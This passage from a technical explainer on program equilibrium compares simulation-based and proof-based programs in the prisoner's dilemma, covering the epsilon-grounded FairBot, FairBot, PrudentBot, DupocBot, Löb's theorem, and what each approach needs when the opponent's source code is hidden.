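Cooper and colleagues also require that the programs still halt if one player replaces their program with one that halts whenever the original would have. This rules out programs that loop forever as a punishment.

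### Why the pirates always run out of depth

Theorem 8 of Cooper and colleagues extends the idea of a time step to all simulationist programs. In a given equilibrium, running Ana's program on a given random list may start simulations, which may start others. Her program's depth on that list is the largest number of layers of simulation beneath it, or 0 if it simulates nothing.

Ana can submit a new program that computes this depth, defects if the depth is at least some number t, and otherwise does what her original program would have done. Ben's program can detect the change only if its own depth is at least t + 1. Any simulation it runs has a smaller depth than its own, so if its depth is t or less, every copy of Ana's program inside it has a depth below t and behaves as before. By the theorem, an equilibrium must deter every such deviation, even though the other players detect it only at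 greater depths.

To see why the pirates can't meet this requirement, let a(t) be the probability that Ana's program has a depth of at least t, and b(t) the same probability for Ben's. Both are 1 at t = 0 and fall towards 0 as t grows, because the programs halt.

1. Choose the largest t for which a(t) is at least 3/4, and let Ana defect at depth t or more.
2. Ben and Cleo can't deter her by defecting, because she would still average at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. They have to hire lawyers.
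3. Suppose, in their favour, that Cleo always detects the deviation. Ben detects it with probability b(t + 1). Ana gains 4 when she defects and he misses it, and loses 1 when he hires a lawyer. To deter her, they need 4a(t)(1 − b(t + 1)) − b(t + 1) ≤ 0, which means that b(t + 1) must be at least 4a(t)/(4a(t) + 1).
4. Since a(t) is at least 3/4, b(t + 1) must be at least 3/4 too.
5. Now let Ben defect at depth t + 1 or more. He is also always among the first two defectors, so the same argument applies to him, and a(t + 2) must be at least 3/4.

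This contradicts the choice of t as the largest number for which a(t) is at least 3/4. Starting from certainty, the required probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.762, 0.753 and so on. They approach 3/4 but never fall below it, so at every depth the chance of going deeper would have to be at least 3/4, which is impossible for programs that halt.

Without shared randomness, therefore, simulationist programs that meet the halting condition cannot make all three pirates cooperate every time. Tennenholtz's programs can, because they compare program texts and so detect every change, even one that hasn't yet changed any move.

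### Does this still hold when the code is hidden?

Equilibria between programs that only run each other remain equilibria when the code is hidden, as long as the rules still allow the kinds of simulation the programs use. The folk theorem for additively separable payoffs still holds if programs can supply the random numbers for a simulation, which uncorrelated ε-grounded programs need to do. The harsher trust game requires even less, because Ana's program only has to run Ben's twice with independent random numbers.

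The proof of an impossibility result carries over to another setting only if players there can still write the deviating program that the proof uses. Ana can still write hers in the ε-grounded pirates example, because it only reads one number from its own list.

The deviating program in the proof of Theorem 8 measures its depth and checks whether its opponents are the programs Ben and Cleo submitted in the equilibrium. If they aren't, it behaves exactly like Ana's original program. Both the measurement and the check seem to need visible code.

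Ana can do the first of these without reading anything during the match. In an equilibrium, she couldn't gain by switching programs even if she knew which ones the others had chosen, so she can put copies of all three equilibrium programs inside her new one. The new program can run these copies on its own list, count the layers, and find the move her original program would have made.

The second compares texts, which is impossible when code is hidden. Ana can leave this check out if the rules only let programs run the submitted programs against each other, because her program then always faces Ben's and Cleo's, even in simulations. The proof still works. Every program in this version of the game is simulationist, so with private lists and the same halting condition, no programs can make the pirates cooperate every time.

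If the rules allow probes, the proof doesn't work as written. Ben's program might run Ana's against two programs that always cooperate. Her new program couldn't distinguish this run from the real match, so it might defect where her original program would cooperate. Ben's program could then detect the deviation at a smaller depth than Theorem 8 assumes. Ana could avoid this if the simulator reported how deeply each run's calls were nested, because her program could then defect only in deep runs. Without such reports, the proof doesn't settle whether probes could help the pirates cooperate.

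The framework for partly hidden programs that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026 doesn't answer this question either, because it assumes a finite set of programs that always halt and return a definite move, and the difficulty here comes from private random numbers.

### What is still uncharacterised

Theorem 8 rules out some outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee that programs can reach the rest. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a government and 99 citizens, who want to sustain a liberal democracy in which everyone pays taxes. The government would gain 1 by becoming a dictatorship, and it loses 100 if every citizen evades taxes. If only some evade, it loses 10 as a democracy and nothing as a dictatorship. Each citizen would gain 1 by evading taxes in a democracy but would be much worse off doing so in a dictatorship.

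To deter citizens who evade only at great depths, the government must reach those depths more often than they do. But at smaller depths, some citizens must be more likely than the government to go deeper, or the government could profit by becoming a dictatorship. These requirements conflict if every player stops with a constant probability at each layer, as ε-grounded programs do. Theorem 8 does not rule out a less regular arrangement, in which the government stops immediately 80% of the time but otherwise tends to go very deep, while citizens nearly always simulate exactly one layer. It is unknown whether any programs can make this arrangement work.

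Cooper and colleagues sketch programs that might sustain more outcomes without shared randomness. Each player would have a separate distribution of time steps, and programs would sample their opponents' moves several times on early time steps and once on later ones. To avoid punishing an opponent for carrying out a punishment, a program would also check whether each simulated move was the right response to what that simulation had seen. They conjecture which outcomes such programs can sustain but don't prove it, and they don't know how far those outcomes fall short of the limit set by Theorem 8.

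The question is open even for two players, where there is only one punisher and so no need to coordinate punishments. Cooper and colleagues consider outcomes that give both players strictly more than their minimax payoffs and where every other pair of strategies would leave at least one player worse off. They also require that small, independent changes to the two strategies hurt at least one player when their separate effects are added up. All such outcomes pass the test of Theorem 8. In these games, the required chance of going deeper shrinks towards zero instead of staying at a level like the pirates' 3/4, so programs that halt could in principle meet it. Nobody has shown that simulationist programs always exist for these outcomes, and Oesterheld named the two-player case when Filan asked him in February 2026 what people should work on next.

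## How do programs cooperate by proof, and why do they need the source?

A program that can read its opponent's code can reason about what the code does and search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, instead of comparing texts as CliqueBot does. The result then doesn't depend on details such as spacing.

A proof here is a text that a computer can check line by line. Most of the programs below use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Arithmetic can express claims about programs and proofs because logicians can code any text as a number. The arguments rely on the proof system being sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

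### "If I cooperate, my opponent cooperates"

The easiest case, which Oesterheld described to Filan, is a program that searches for a proof of the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent".

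If Ana and Ben both submit CIMCIC, both halves of the sentence are about the same program facing the same opponent. The sentence then has the form "if X, then X", which is very easy to prove, so both programs cooperate.

If Ben's file has an extra space, the two halves of the sentence are about different texts. Oesterheld considered the sentence still relatively easy to prove, because the space doesn't change what Ben's program does. A small complication is that Ana's program needs a proof of "if Ana's cooperates, Ben's cooperates", while Ben's needs a proof of the converse, and each program faces a slightly different opponent. Löb's theorem, explained below, resolves this.

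No opponent can exploit CIMCIC. It cooperates only if it has proved that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent does too. The earlier problem with false premises does not arise, because CIMCIC cooperates when it finds a proof, which makes the premise true.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues studied a program that drops the "if":

```
FairBot (opponent):
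    if there is a proof that run(opponent ‖ FairBot) = C:  return C
    otherwise:  return D
```

FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent cooperates, so no opponent can earn 4 against it. If two FairBots cooperate, each earns 3, which is the most either player could get against a FairBot, so they form a program equilibrium.

Both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this in an unpublished draft in 2012, according to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. The result is surprising because Ana's program seems to need a proof that Ben's finds a proof that Ana's finds a proof, and so on, which no finite text could contain. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, roughly 95% predicted defection, even after five minutes of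 discussion.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "P has a proof", and put ⊢ in front of anything the system can prove. Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P itself.

Everything a sound system proves is true, so □P → P holds for every P, but the system can't prove this for every P. For example, let P be "1 = 2". Proving □P → P then amounts to proving that 1 = 2 has no proof, and so that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this could also prove 1 = 2. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

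With two FairBots, there is a special reason why a proof of cooperation would make cooperation true: the programs act on such proofs. Let A be "Ana's program cooperates with Ben's" and B be "Ben's program cooperates with Ana's". The system can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is what the two programs' code does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This follows from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof that both cooperate can extract a proof about each.
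4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. Line 4 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

Since "A and B" has a proof, both programs' searches succeed, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. Howard wrote his CliqueBot in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so the two CliqueBots would have defected against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that FairBots written in those two ways would cooperate. FairBots can even use different axioms. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent and another assumes it isn't, but they still cooperate because each can prove everything in the argument above.

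The argument also covers the reworded CIMCICs. A proof of "A and B" can be extended in a line or two to prove "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", which the two programs need to prove. Line 4 therefore holds for them too, and they cooperate. Critch and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that CIMCIC cooperates with a FairBot whose limit on proof length is high enough.

### Why the search doesn't run in circles

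When two plain copiers play each other, no run can return a move until the run it started returns one. FairBot instead checks candidate proofs one at a time, without running its opponent, and each check takes a finite number of steps whatever the opponent does.

That leaves the worry that the proof itself would have to be infinitely long. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this by replacing the endless nesting with one sentence that refers to itself. Let J be "both programs cooperate", and let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then J". The proof goes as follows:

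1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together, these give a proof of J.
2. A proof of J makes both programs cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, then J.
3. But "if Ψ has a proof, then J" is Ψ. We have therefore just proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, J follows.

The ε-grounded FairBot needs some copy in the chain to cooperate without any evidence. FairBot never does that.

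The result depends on which move the programs try to prove. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that C and D are only labels in the logic. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The argument above, with D in place of C, shows that each finds a proof that the other defects. Filan compared this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where you want to set up the good one.

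### Proofs of limited length

If no proof exists, FairBot as defined above searches forever and never defects. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore assume an oracle that reports whether a proof exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016; journal version 2019) replaces the oracle with a limit on proof length. Critch's program searches all proofs of up to k characters and defects if none shows that the other program cooperates. Later papers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

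If k is 10, no useful proof is short enough, so DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot. With a large enough k, two DupocBots cooperate. In the notation used here, □ₖP means "P has a proof of at most k characters", and P(k) is a claim that mentions k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". Critch proved that if the system can prove, for every k, that □ₖP(k) → P(k), then it can prove P(k) for every k above some threshold.

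These proofs fit within the limit because one general argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular k only adds some lines that write out the number, and the number of digits in k grows much more slowly than k itself. For example, raising k from a thousand to a million makes the limit a thousand times larger but the proof only slightly longer.

Ana and Ben don't have to choose the same limit, as long as both are above a threshold. Their programs can also randomise. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability 0.95 if it proves that its opponent cooperates at least that often. Two such programs cooperate with each other at least 90% of the time.

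Searching for a proof by going through all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on how each program is written, so the programs would need a more efficient general search.

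With a limit on proof length, the clarity of an opponent's code also matters. DupocBot defects against a program that would cooperate when the program's code is too tangled for a proof of its cooperation to fit in k characters. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards programmers for writing programs whose cooperation others can verify.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their example, much like Oesterheld's rock, is that nobody feels obliged to infect their friends to repay a cold virus for not making them sicker.

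PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns 4.

FairBot passes both checks, but proving that it defects against DefectBot requires more than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects there because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can prove that DefectBot defects, so it could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. Proving that FairBot's search fails therefore requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot do this check in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The Löb argument then works as before, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy. If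 it used plain Peano arithmetic for both checks, it would defect against its own copy.

PrudentBot needs the check on DefectBot to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program can't distinguish the two if it only proves things about its own match. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does CooperateBot. Both opponents look the same to the program, so it cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

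### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The obvious argument uses symmetry. CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D exchanged, so exchanging the letters in both programs gives the same match with the players swapped. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

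But swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof system. For example, if the system represented C as 0 and D as 1, a sentence about C might have a shorter proof than the same sentence with C and D swapped. One program's search could then find a proof while the other program's corresponding search reached its limit without finding one.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system that treats the two moves alike. They gave Peano arithmetic one extra symbol for each move, plus an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then produces a valid proof of the mirror-image sentence that is exactly as long. Their names for programs also contain the move symbols, because if a sentence named a program by an ordinary number, the swap would leave that number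 unchanged, and the sentence would still be about DupocBot when it should now be about CupodBot.

With these changes, mirror-image searches always succeed or fail together, so the symmetry argument works. If Ana submits DupocBot and Ben submits CupodBot, she earns 4 and he earns 0, whatever k is. Ana's program searches for a proof that Ben's cooperates, and Ben's searches for a proof that Ana's defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of k characters or fewer.

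Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They chose the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger form of this fact.

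The work also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. With a large enough proof-search limit, it defects against everybody, just as the program searching for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent defects" cooperates with everybody. In both cases, acting on the proof makes the premise of the proven statement false.

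### Proving that a search failed

PrudentBot is harder to build with a limit on proof length because it has to prove that another program's search fails. Such a proof can be longer than any proof the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, and "this program defects" is a true sentence with no proof of k characters or fewer.

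One version of PrudentBot uses the same limit for both of its checks. It is unknown whether this version cooperates with DupocBot or with a copy of itself. It cooperates with both if the necessary proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise defects against both. Showing that they fit would also settle an open problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no contradiction of a given length. Without a limit, PrudentBot could avoid this problem by using a stronger proof system, but with a limit it can only switch to a larger limit.

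DupocBot doesn't need proofs about failed searches to cooperate with its own copy. In the library of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed, DupocBot is the only program that appears in every equilibrium where both sides always cooperate. Each player submits it with probability at least 1/9 in each of these equilibria.

### Where the source code is indispensable

Suppose the organiser hides the code and lets programs run each other but not read each other. Ana submits FairBot anyway. It gets stuck before the search begins, because the sentence it wants to prove is about Ben's particular program and has to contain that program's text, or a number that codes it. About a sealed object, FairBot can prove only what is true of every possible program. (It also needs its own text, but Ana can build that in with a quine.)

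Line 1 of the argument for two FairBots again requires the code, because the system proves □A → B by examining what Ben's program does with a proof. Ana's program could run Ben's a thousand times and find that it cooperates with every opponent that provably cooperates, but this would only be evidence that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. Löb's theorem requires a proof of this, so it isn't enough for it to be true or for Ana to be nearly certain of it.

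Ben's program likewise needs Ana's code in order to prove □B → A. Lines 2 and 3 and Löb's theorem hold for any sentences, so they don't depend on either player's code.

CIMCIC also needs its opponent's code, even when it plays against a copy of itself. In that case it only has to prove a statement of the form "if X, then X", which is trivial, but it has to read the opponent's code to know that both halves of the statement are the same.

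PrudentBot's check of how its opponent plays against DefectBot concerns a single move. If the opponent is deterministic and the rules allow probes, a program could also learn that move by running the opponent against DefectBot. PrudentBot still needs the opponent's code to prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot itself.

FairBot and PrudentBot need their opponent's source code, but their moves don't depend on how it is worded. Barasz and colleagues prove that both treat two opponents identically whenever Peano arithmetic can prove that those opponents always make the same moves. For the Löb argument, FairBot needs its opponent's code only to determine how that opponent responds to a proof.

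Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions supplying this information without software. Each inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement contains no promise or penalty. It works only if the attached inspection records show that each institution cooperates once it knows the other will. If the records instead showed that each would defect once it could predict the other's defection, inspection could make both defect, as it does with two CupodBots.

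## What is lost, and what is gained, by running instead of proving?

Before the 2014 tournament with hidden code, a participant asked how to tell CooperateBot from a program that defects once in ten million runs. The organiser replied that you can't, and that guessing well from a few simulations was part of the challenge. If the code were visible, you could look for the line with that number in it.

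If such a program is run n times, the chance that every run returns C is (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ. For Ana to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one defection, this has to fall to 5%, which requires

n = ln(20) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million runs

At a millisecond per run, that takes more than eight hours, but the tournament allowed only five seconds per move. If Ana sees only Cs in 1,000 runs, she can rule out, with the same confidence, only programs that defect more than about 0.3% of the time.

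### Copying a single sample

The ε-grounded FairBot runs Ben's program at most once and copies the result, so it doesn't need to estimate how reliable the program is. With ε = 0.05, the formula derived earlier gives Ben an expected payoff of 3 − 1.85q if his program defects with probability q. If q is one in ten million, Ana will almost certainly never see him defect, but defecting still lowers his expected payoff.

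FairBot reacts much more sharply because it has to prove that Ben's program cooperates whatever random numbers the program receives. If one list of numbers in ten million leads to a defection, no such proof exists, and FairBot defects every time. A more lenient prover could cooperate whenever it proves that Ben's program cooperates at least 95% of the time, but then Ben could defect 5% of the time unpunished. The table compares what Ben earns against all three.

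| Ben defects with probability | Against ε-grounded FairBot (ε = 0.05) | Against FairBot | Against the lenient prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | just under 3 | just over 0 | just over 3 |
| 0.05 | 2.91 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |

Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear whether you should always defect against someone who cooperates 95% of the time. He thought that in games with several ways to cooperate, a player who cooperates in slightly the wrong way should still get a decent outcome. Copying a sample provides this leniency automatically, but it deters defection only if the punishment takes away more than the defection gains. The punishment was too small in the harsher trust game, where Ben could keep all 6, so Ana's program had to run his twice.

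### What the blind cooperation costs

The bottom row of the table shows a small loss that FairBot avoids. Against DefectBot, FairBot gets 1, while an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 gets 0.95 and lets DefectBot get 1.15. This matters only if Ana meets opponents that defect regardless of what her program does. If a fifth of her opponents were DefectBots, she would average 0.01 less per match than with FairBot.

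A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer. DefectBot's advantage over her is 4ε, and a chain averages (1 − ε)/ε further calls. The product of the two is 4(1 − ε), which is close to 4 for any small ε, so halving the advantage roughly doubles the number of calls. With ε = 0.001, the advantage is 0.004 and a chain averages 999 further calls.

A proof search has no such trade-off, but it can still be very long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and a program that goes through them in alphabetical order might have to check most of them. Duclaux and colleagues call the search in their model finite but computationally impractical. They worked out how their programs play by proving theorems about them, without running the searches.

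A simulator's running time depends more on the opponent's speed than a prover's does. If each program does two seconds of other work each time it runs, Ana's program with ε = 0.05 takes an average of 40 seconds against its own copy. A prover never runs its opponent, so slow code doesn't delay it unless the code is also hard to reason about.

To save time, Filan suggested that an ε-grounded FairBot could first check whether its opponent is a copy or a known variant of itself, and cooperate at once if so. An extra space in the opponent's code would defeat this check, so he also suggested adding some proof search. Like Oesterheld's clever compiler, these checks require the source code. But in a pure simulation game, the organiser has both files and could run such a compiler for the players without showing either file to anyone.

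### Opponents that don't answer

Suppose Ana's program has been running Ben's for an hour without getting a move. The run so far doesn't show what Ben's program will do, or whether it will return a move in the next minute. A program that searches for proofs about Ben's code doesn't have to wait for that code to finish. It may find a short proof that Ben's program loops forever, and if it finds nothing useful, it stops at its limit on proof length and defects.

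Limiting a prover's resources doesn't protect it from mistakes, however. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that any program with limited resources can fail to reach a conclusion about its opponent, whatever method it uses. DupocBot can reach its limit on proof length, just as BudgetBot can run out of time.

The theory of simulation mostly assumes that programs halt against each other. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined if they don't. When Cooper and colleagues ask whether a player could gain by switching programs, they consider only replacements that halt. Their equilibria therefore don't cover a player who stalls on purpose, and the organiser needs a separate rule for that, such as counting a stalled program as a defector. Even then, the other player has to wait until the organiser stops the match.

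### Recognising a program

A program that can't read its opponent's code can't be a CliqueBot. It can still cooperate with its own copy, as the ε-grounded FairBot does without recognising it, but recognition has other uses. In the JavaScript tournament that Filan entered, each person could submit up to three programs, and there was a betting market on which program would win. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to write two programs that cooperated with the third and defected against everyone else, and to bet on the third.

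With hidden code, the two helpers would have to recognise the third program by its behaviour. If the rules allow probes, its author could give it an unusual pattern of moves against 20 agreed test programs. There are about a million possible patterns, so another entry is unlikely to match by accident. But anyone who learned the pattern could copy it and get the same help.

Hiding the code also protects programs from being singled out. Duclaux and colleagues define DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. It recognises DupocBot by checking whether its opponent's code is identical to DupocBot's. If it couldn't read code, it would need a behavioural test for DupocBot, and it would also defect against any other program that passed the test.

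### Programs that are easier to run than to understand

Oesterheld told Filan that he really likes the proof-based work, but wondered which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Filan took proofs in these models to stand for well-founded beliefs that players might have about each other, and hoped that something like Löb's theorem would still hold for such beliefs. Oesterheld also took the models somewhat metaphorically. The ε-grounded FairBot needs no such reinterpretation, because it works as written against any opponent that returns a move when run.

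Simulation can also be used when the programs are large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a player's program could even be a written prompt for a language model. Another program can run the model on that prompt and see the resulting move without any theory of what happens inside the model.

Even ordinary code can be easier to run than to reason about. Suppose Ben's program checks that every even number from 4 to a million is the sum of two primes, defects if it finds an exception, and otherwise cooperates. Mathematicians have checked far beyond a million without finding an exception, so it always cooperates. Ana's program can run it in perhaps a few seconds. A proof that it cooperates exists, but unless there is a shortcut, the proof has to go through the same numbers and may far exceed DupocBot's limit. DupocBot would then defect against Ben's program but cooperate with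 CooperateBot, although both always cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot treats them the same, as long as nobody imposes a time limit that only CooperateBot meets.

Provers may also need to agree on a proof system. FairBots with different axioms can still cooperate, as the previous section showed, but PrudentBot is less flexible. Filan noted that if one program accidentally uses a proof system that is too strong, others have difficulty proving things about it. Suppose Ana submits PrudentBot, whose check on DefectBot uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Ben submits a FairBot that searches for proofs in that same stronger system. To prove that Ben's program defects against DefectBot, Ana's would have to use the stronger system to prove that system's own consistency, which is impossible if the system is consistent. Her check fails, so both programs defect and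 each player gets 1. If Ben's FairBot had used plain Peano arithmetic, each would have got 3.

Two ε-grounded FairBots don't need a common proof system or even the same ε to cooperate. But with three or more players, simulators may have to share a list of random numbers.

Simulation also lets players keep their code private, though not everyone wants to. Oesterheld imagined a charity that publishes the program it uses to decide how much to give to other charities, so that they can respond to it. He also mentioned auctions, where the seller usually announces the rule for choosing a winner but the bidders reveal nothing comparable. Privacy matters more when the program contains other valuable information, as a trading program does. But if the rules allow probes, Ana can still learn how a deterministic program plays against any opponents she can write, by running it against each one.

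### When a prover meets a simulator

Players who disagree about which method is better can still cooperate. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld asked what happens if one player submits a simulation-based program and the other a proof-based one. Suppose Ana submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Ben submits FairBot. Let A be "Ana's program cooperates with Ben's" and B be "Ben's program cooperates with Ana's". As before, □A means that A has a proof. The system can prove each of these lines:

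1. □A → B. Ben's program cooperates if it finds a proof that Ana's does.
2. B → A. Ana's program either cooperates blindly or copies Ben's program, so if his cooperates, hers does too.
3. □A → A. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. A. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Ben's search therefore finds a proof of A, and his program cooperates. When Ana's program runs his, it gets C and cooperates too.

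Line 2 doesn't mention proofs, because Ana's program responds to Ben's move itself. This makes the match even easier for CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If Ben submits CIMCIC, line 2 is that statement, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem. Oesterheld's note explains the compatibility by comparing play against an ε-grounded FairBot to play against a copy of yourself.

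Peano arithmetic has no notion of chance, so the note treats the program's random numbers as an endless list of zeros and ones in its input. If ε is 1/16, for example, the program cooperates without running its opponent when the first four entries are all 0, and runs its opponent otherwise. Line 2 then needs only two cases, one for lists that begin with four zeros and one for all others. The harder statement that two ε-grounded FairBots halt with probability 1 isn't needed here.

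PrudentBot's original check rejects Ana's program, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore gave PrudentBot a tolerance θ, so that it only has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This works if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 1/16, PrudentBot can go through the 16 possible beginnings of the list and confirm that 15 of them lead to defection, so any θ up to 15/16 is low enough. (The wording of this result in the note puts the borderline case on the wrong side, but the proof has it right.)

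If the tolerance is too strict, cooperation fails. With ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.99, PrudentBot defects and Ana's program usually copies the defection. Ben gets 1.15 and Ana gets 0.95, although both players submitted programs designed to cooperate.

Oesterheld combined these results with earlier ones into a single theorem about FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot with a tolerance of at most 1 − ε, and the ε-grounded FairBot with a positive ε of at most 2/3. Any two of these programs cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot isn't compatible with any of them.

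Ana's program doesn't need the random draw against Ben's FairBot. FairBot never runs other programs, so even the plain copier would make one call and stop. But that call must run Ben's entire proof search, which could take longer than many ordinary nested calls. The note leaves out limits on proof length and running time. With a time limit, Ana's program would probably run out of time before Ben's had finished.

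### If only one player can read

In this match, Ana's program never reads Ben's code, so the organiser could hide Ben's code from Ana while showing hers to Ben, and both programs would still cooperate. Ben's program needs Ana's text to prove line 2, and it can contain its own text for line 1. When Ana's program runs Ben's, the simulator has to give the simulated copy her code too, as in the real match. The two programs also remain in equilibrium, because neither player could earn more than 3 against the other's program even when both programs' code was visible, and hiding Ben's code leaves Ana with fewer alternatives.

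If only Ana can read, the same two programs fail to reach mutual cooperation. Ben's FairBot has no code to reason about, so suppose it defects by default. It then acts like DefectBot against Ana's program, and Ana gets 0.95 while Ben gets 1.15. Ben would do better to submit an ε-grounded FairBot himself.

So Ana can cooperate with a prover whose code she can't see, but only if she lets it read hers. Her code must also be clear enough for Ben's program to reason about. If she replaced the ε-grounded FairBot with a neural network that behaved identically, Ben's program would probably find no proof and defect.

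### Partial information about the opponent

Players might also know something about an opponent's program without having its full code. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much a program needs to know before cooperation becomes possible. They reused their library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, JusticeBot, DBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Their payoffs are each 1 lower than the ones used here, which doesn't affect the players' incentives.

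Each program receives only a belief about which of the eight it is facing. It works out what it would do against each of them, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called caution. Suppose a program would cooperate with DupocBot and JusticeBot but not with DefectBot, and its belief is 70% DupocBot, 20% JusticeBot and 10% DefectBot. The total is 90%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.9 or less.

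The beliefs are blurred versions of the truth. The actual opponent gets the highest probability, and other programs get less the more they differ from it. Duclaux and colleagues measured difference in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight opponents two programs behave differently against. The syntactic measure counts how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code. Less blurring means more transparency, which they measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.5 means a guess drawn at random from the belief provides 1.5 bits on average.

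They varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and computed all the equilibria at each step for several levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
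| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end up defecting, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency. In those ranges, populations keep cycling, and both programs cooperate in about 20% of matches. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

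A caution of 1 requires full transparency because a blurred belief never completely rules out any program. With a blurred belief, a program this cautious cooperates only if it would cooperate with all eight candidates, including DefectBot. Cautions of 0.5 to 0.7 require less transparency with syntactic beliefs than with behavioural ones, and the reverse is true at 0.8 and 0.9.

These results assume that DupocBot can't find short enough proofs that DBot and EBot cooperate with it. Whether it can is one of the open questions about proofs of failed searches. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

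### How close is a blurred belief to black-box access?

Duclaux and colleagues calculated the behavioural beliefs from a complete table of how all eight programs play each other, then gave them to the programs. No program in the experiment gathers its own evidence by running its opponent.

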